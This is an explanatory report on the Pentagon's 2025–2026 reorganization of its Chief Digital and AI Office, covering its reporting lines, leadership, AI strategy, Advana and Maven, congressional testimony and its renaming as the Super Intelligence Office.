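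Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act by the autumn of 2026. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A month later, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its Senate bill number.

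The Senate version could affect who oversees the CDAO. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would also be the department's chief information officer and the secretary's principal cyber adviser. Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending, reported that an official, apparently the same one, would also oversee the CDAO to keep AI in line with cyber operations. The committee's description of the post does not include overseeing the CDAO, so it is unclear whether the office would leave Michael's organization or answer to two under secretaries. The House Armed Services Committee only encouraged the department to review how it organizes cyber and information technology.

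Other proposals would have added to the office's work or called for a study of its structure. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reported that section 1512 of the House committee's bill would direct the CDAO's head to set up a framework for rapidly deploying AI models. In June 2026 Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed, in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), to name the CDAO's head in law as the leader of the department's AI coordination. The amendment would also have required the secretary to assess the head's performance, including any faults in the office's structure, but it did not specify whom the head should report to. A Senate bill, reproduced in Congress Docket's *Defense Science Board study on optimal organizational structure for digital engineering solutions*, would have asked a panel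 of outside advisers to determine the best structure for AI and data work in the secretary's office.

### The "Department of War" title

On 5 September 2025, three weeks after Feinberg's memo, President Trump issued Executive Order 14347, which introduced "Department of War" as a secondary title for the department. Feinberg began to use the title deputy secretary of war, and Michael became under secretary of war for research and engineering. Formally changing the department's name takes an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*), so defense laws such as the fiscal 2026 act still refer to the secretary of defense.

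The two names can make documents from this period confusing. Michael's office announced his swearing-in in May 2025, more than three months before the order, but the online version of the announcement calls him under secretary of war. It also gives Robert Gates, who left the Pentagon in 2011, the title secretary of war. Someone evidently edited the page later. The different titles do not indicate a new post or another change in the CDAO's reporting line.

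### Michael's recruiting and Matty's departure

Michael had taken over an office that was short of experienced people. In December 2025 he told reporters that he had to "rebuild talent" and was on a "recruiting binge". Every week, on what he called "recruiting Tuesdays", he and his team emailed, phoned and interviewed candidates for the CDAO and the rest of Research and Engineering.

He also gave his own explanation for the shortage in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*. The CDAO once had some great engineers, he said, but "because it wasn't moving to capability, a lot of the good talent left." Replacing them was hard because AI experts could earn far more in private industry, so he tried to persuade candidates that the mission was important and they would learn a lot.

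Slow progress may well have driven some engineers away, but it cannot be the only reason they left, since members of the Defense Digital Service had blamed DOGE for their resignations. Many of the best-known departures also came before Michael took office in May, and he acknowledged knowing the office's earlier history only from the outside.

In mid-December DefenseScoop reported that the CDAO's head, Douglas Matty, was also leaving, to work on Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defense system for the United States. He had led the office for about eight months, half of them under Michael. GenAI.mil had just opened, and Michael's recommendations on the charter, Advana and Maven were due on 12 December, so his successor would have to carry out decisions that Matty had helped prepare. Mapes, by then the principal deputy, became acting head until the department could hire a replacement.

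## A new chief, a wider reorganization and a new name, 2026

### Stanley and the January memos

Andy Mapes ran the CDAO for about a month. On 12 January 2026, at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, Hegseth announced that Cameron Stanley would be its next permanent head. Stanley, an Air Force veteran, had led Project Maven and had worked on national security at Amazon Web Services, according to CDO Magazine (2026). The department's own account of the speech, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, adds that Stanley's team included other people from private companies. By mid-February Stanley was also the senior official for applied AI, one of Michael's six critical technology areas.

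That evening the department released three memos, all dated 9 January. One reorganized the Pentagon's innovation offices, another set out the AI strategy that Feinberg had ordered in August, and the third broke up Advana. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* credits all three to Hegseth, although the Advana memo is on the deputy secretary's letterhead.

Hegseth signed the strategy 88 days after Feinberg's deadline. However, its tracking number ends in 25, while those on the other two memos end in 26, which suggests that a draft existed in 2025. The Advana decision came four weeks after Michael's recommendations were due, so he may have submitted them on time. The memos addressed the CDAO's charter only through a general order to revise all charters to match the new policy.

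### Six organizations under one technology chief

In the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), Hegseth called the innovation offices "a tangle of overlapping organizations and confused authority". He made Michael the department's only chief technology officer, with six organizations to lead:

- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new military technology
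- the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial products
- the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons and systems
- the CDAO, which supplies data and AI infrastructure
- the Test Resource Management Center, which manages the department's test resources
- the Office of Strategic Capital, which steers private investment toward critical technologies

Hegseth also replaced three coordinating councils with a single group under Michael and told him to review each organization's strategy and projects every year.

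For the CDAO, this mostly confirmed the August move. It changed more for the Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office, whose directors report by law to the secretary and the deputy secretary respectively. Hegseth could not remove those reporting lines, so he gave Michael supervision of the two organizations' planning, budgets and administration. Breaking Defense predicted that a director who tried to bypass Michael would get little sympathy from Hegseth or Feinberg.

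Mike Brown, a former director of the Defense Innovation Unit, welcomed the plan. "We kind of had 1,000 flowers bloom, and it became confusing," he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. Jack Shanahan, who had criticized the August move, liked the reasoning but predicted friction and asked where a company with a good idea should now go. Mike Groen, who succeeded Shanahan at JAIC, agreed with him and looked forward to "the day we stop writing org charts and start writing code".

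Hegseth's memo partly answers Shanahan's question. Companies with a finished product were to go to the Defense Innovation Unit, and a separate engineering office would publish unsolved military problems. But the CDAO still advertised its own Tradewind marketplace on its website in 2026, so companies selling AI had at least three places to try.

### The AI strategy

The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) centers on seven Pace-Setting Projects. Several involve AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

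| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster simulation with AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
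| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterring adversaries through changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Commercial AI models for all staff, at every level of classification |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | A standard method for building and deploying AI agents |

Each project has a single leader and a sponsoring organization. The leaders must demonstrate progress to Feinberg and Michael every month. Hegseth wanted the intended users to give a first demonstration within six months. Through the monthly reports, the CDAO regained some of the regular contact with the deputy secretary that it had lost in August.

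Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the department launched Agent Network in late June, within the six months. Yet Stanley had told Congress in May that the CDAO had launched all seven projects, so officials seem to use the word "launch" loosely.

The strategy also strengthened the CDAO's ability to obtain data. Anyone who refused a CDAO request for data now had to justify the refusal to Michael within seven days, and he could resolve it or take it to Feinberg. The fixed procedure and deadline partly settle the earlier doubts about the office's authority over data. The CDAO also benefits somewhat from its new place in the hierarchy, since an under secretary has to deal with each refusal.

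Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also wanted funding decisions to depend mainly on how much people used a system and what it did for their mission. The CDAO was to write the measures for both, so it would set the standard for projects in which it had a large stake.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the strategy treated AI "like electricity", as something many systems need. He expected the CDAO to concentrate more on data and less on being a clearinghouse for AI programs. The new rules on data fit his view, but several of the seven projects look like the stand-alone AI programs he hoped the department would avoid.

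Hegseth named existing AI programs, a reserve withheld from other budgets and the One Big Beautiful Bill as funding sources for the work, but gave no amounts. Congress had passed that law in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure separate from the yearly defense budget. Reconciliation money can start a project quickly, but once it is gone, the department will have to pay to run data centers and AI services from its regular budget.

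### Advana, Maven and the people in charge

The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) divided Advana among three teams. The first would build the War Data Platform, a common layer through which AI agents and other software could access the department's data. The second would run Advana for Financial Management, to help the department earn a clean audit of its fiscal 2028 accounts. The third would review the remaining applications and move the useful ones to the new platform.

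The split returned some control to the comptroller, whose office had started Advana in 2019. The comptroller would name a program manager for the financial part and have the same independence there as a military service.

The staffing orders suggest that Advana was still short of people after the losses of 2025. Within 30 days the CDAO had to move more of its Advana staff to the financial team. It also had to borrow engineers from the Navy and hire through Tech Force, a new federal program for recruiting technologists.

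In September 2026 the War Data Platform received a clean "SOC 1 Type 2" opinion, according to a department release on Newsroom America, meaning an auditor found its financial controls well designed and effective over a period. The opinion helps with the 2028 audit, but it covers only the platform's controls, not the department's accounts or whether commanders can find data more easily than they could on the old Advana.

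Early in 2026 the department's leaders ordered the CDAO to turn the Maven Smart System into a program of record. In testimony in May, Stanley described the change as still under way. He also said that traditional programs of record "are built for scale – but they are not built for speed", and that older ones had too often delivered tools that were already obsolete. The department seems to have decided that Maven, which was already in wide use, now needed stable funding more than flexibility. The CDAO did not have to recommend whether to make the War Data Platform a program of record until 270 days after the platform was fully working.

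The department also separated the posts of CDAO head and chief data officer, and the Advana memo lists the two as different officials. Gavin Kliger, a former DOGE staff member, became chief data officer.

The CDAO's February 2025 leadership chart divided the deputies by function, but by mid-2026 its website listed deputies by area of use, with Davey Gibian responsible for warfighting and Rob Malpass for intelligence. The two large platforms each had a program director, Molly Solsbury for Maven and Liz Chirico for the War Data Platform. The new structure matched the strategy's grouping of projects and let outsiders see who was responsible for each platform.

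### Testing and responsible AI

The new structure makes it hard to trace the staff who had checked AI systems under the deputy for acquisition and assurance. That deputy's title is gone, but the new deputies or the platform directors could have taken over the work. The Test Resource Management Center, also under Michael, develops technology for continuous testing, but that is a different job from deciding whether a particular model is reliable enough to use.

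The department's policy on testing did change. In the strategy, Hegseth listed testing and certification among possible "blockers" to fast deployment. He had Michael set up a board that could waive any requirement not fixed by law. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In his Texas speech, Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department, and he rejected what he called "equitable AI". The CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks for a model's objectivity, which would then be a main criterion for buying it. Contracts for AI services would have to allow "any lawful use". The office still had evaluation work to do, but of a different kind, because a benchmark for ideological slant is little help to a commander who needs to know whether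 a model can recognize a vehicle correctly.

In January, Clark asked how the military would know that an AI tool's results were accurate enough to act on. In written testimony in May, Stanley described many uses of AI in combat but did not explain how the office checks a tool's accuracy before units rely on it.

### Stanley's testimony

On 14 May 2026 Stanley appeared before the House subcommittee that had heard from Matty a year earlier. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, offered these figures as evidence of progress:

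- GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users and over 60,000 AI agents, and the department had trained more than 30,000 people to use it.
- The CDAO had cut the time to award one flexible type of contract from years to "as little as 45 days".
- Maven had more than 50,000 users. With the War Data Platform, it had helped US forces strike about 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February.

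If the department's own figures are right, about 40 percent of its 3 million staff had used GenAI.mil within five months of its opening, which is fast for any large organization. Stanley did not say how many used it regularly, and only about one user in 40 had received training. The 45 days is the CDAO's best result, and no average was given.

Stanley's claims about the war are harder to assess. He said Maven and the War Data Platform had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", but also that coordinating targets in the region now took hours instead of weeks. He may have meant different steps in the process, but he did not define either one. The number of targets does not show how many strikes hit the wrong thing or how many the military would have carried out without the software. At least one figure in the statement is wrong. He said the department owned 640 million acres of land,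 which is roughly what the entire federal government owns.

None of this isolates the effect of moving the CDAO under Michael. Stanley traced Maven's success to methods its team had developed since 2017, especially sending engineers to work beside the software's users. The war would have increased demand for Maven whoever the CDAO reported to, and the contracts behind GenAI.mil predated the move.

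Maven kept growing after the hearing. By September it had more than 100,000 users, a Pentagon official said in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. It had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data, the CDAO's head said in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's reporting line

In January Hegseth had also chosen Owen West, a former assistant secretary of defense, to run the Defense Innovation Unit from March. West cut the unit's areas of work from seven to three, all related to drones, autonomous warfare and the networks that link sensors to weapons.

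West took a leave of absence in the autumn to help create the Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for drones and robots that Hegseth had announced on 30 September. His deputy, Travis Metz, became acting director. In *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (Vincent, 2026), an official said that Metz would report directly to Hegseth and that the unit was "in the same place" as before. The law already required the unit's director to report to the secretary, so the October change of director probably did not alter the reporting line or reverse the January reorganization.

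West and Metz, like Kliger, had worked for DOGE, in their case inside the Pentagon. Metz had also led the Drone Dominance Program, whose team was helping the CDAO test Swarm Forge. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), West was still working on the new command at the end of November, when he and a colleague set a date of October 2027 for it to begin operating.

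### The Super Intelligence Office

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House argued that the old term no longer adequately described what the technology could do.

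The order defines "super intelligence" using federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which includes quite simple systems that make predictions or recommendations. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people.

On 13 November the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) and began moving the office's website from AI.mil to SI.mil. Stanley called the change "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" in the announcement, which Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reproduced. The department said existing programs, requests for proposals and partnerships would continue uninterrupted.

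The office's legal position stayed the same. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording until someone formally amends them, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Stanley therefore keeps, under his old title, the powers over data that Congress gave the office's head. In the order, Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, but only Congress can enact one. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would not adopt the term for ordinary AI (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). In early December the State and Energy departments were still using both terms.

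The new name omits "Digital", although the office still runs the War Data Platform. The Defense Innovation Board had already found that many people in the Pentagon overlooked the office's responsibility for data, and the new name may make this problem worse.

By late November the leadership page of the redesigned website showed only Stanley and Mapes, Vincent reported, and the other positions were no longer listed. An anonymous source told her that Solsbury, an Army colonel, no longer directed the Maven program and suggested that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven or provide a current organization chart.

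Savan Kong, formerly the department's first chief experience officer, accepted that new leaders reorganize. "But who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail," he said. He and others argued that Congress, companies and the troops who depend on these tools need to know who is accountable for them. A former military official said secrecy about a system so deeply involved in military operations increased the risk of misuse.

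The office was still revising its website, so some of the missing names could return. But spokespeople also declined to answer when a reporter asked them directly, which the website revision does not explain. As of 24 November the department had not named a new Maven director or said whether Solsbury still held the job.
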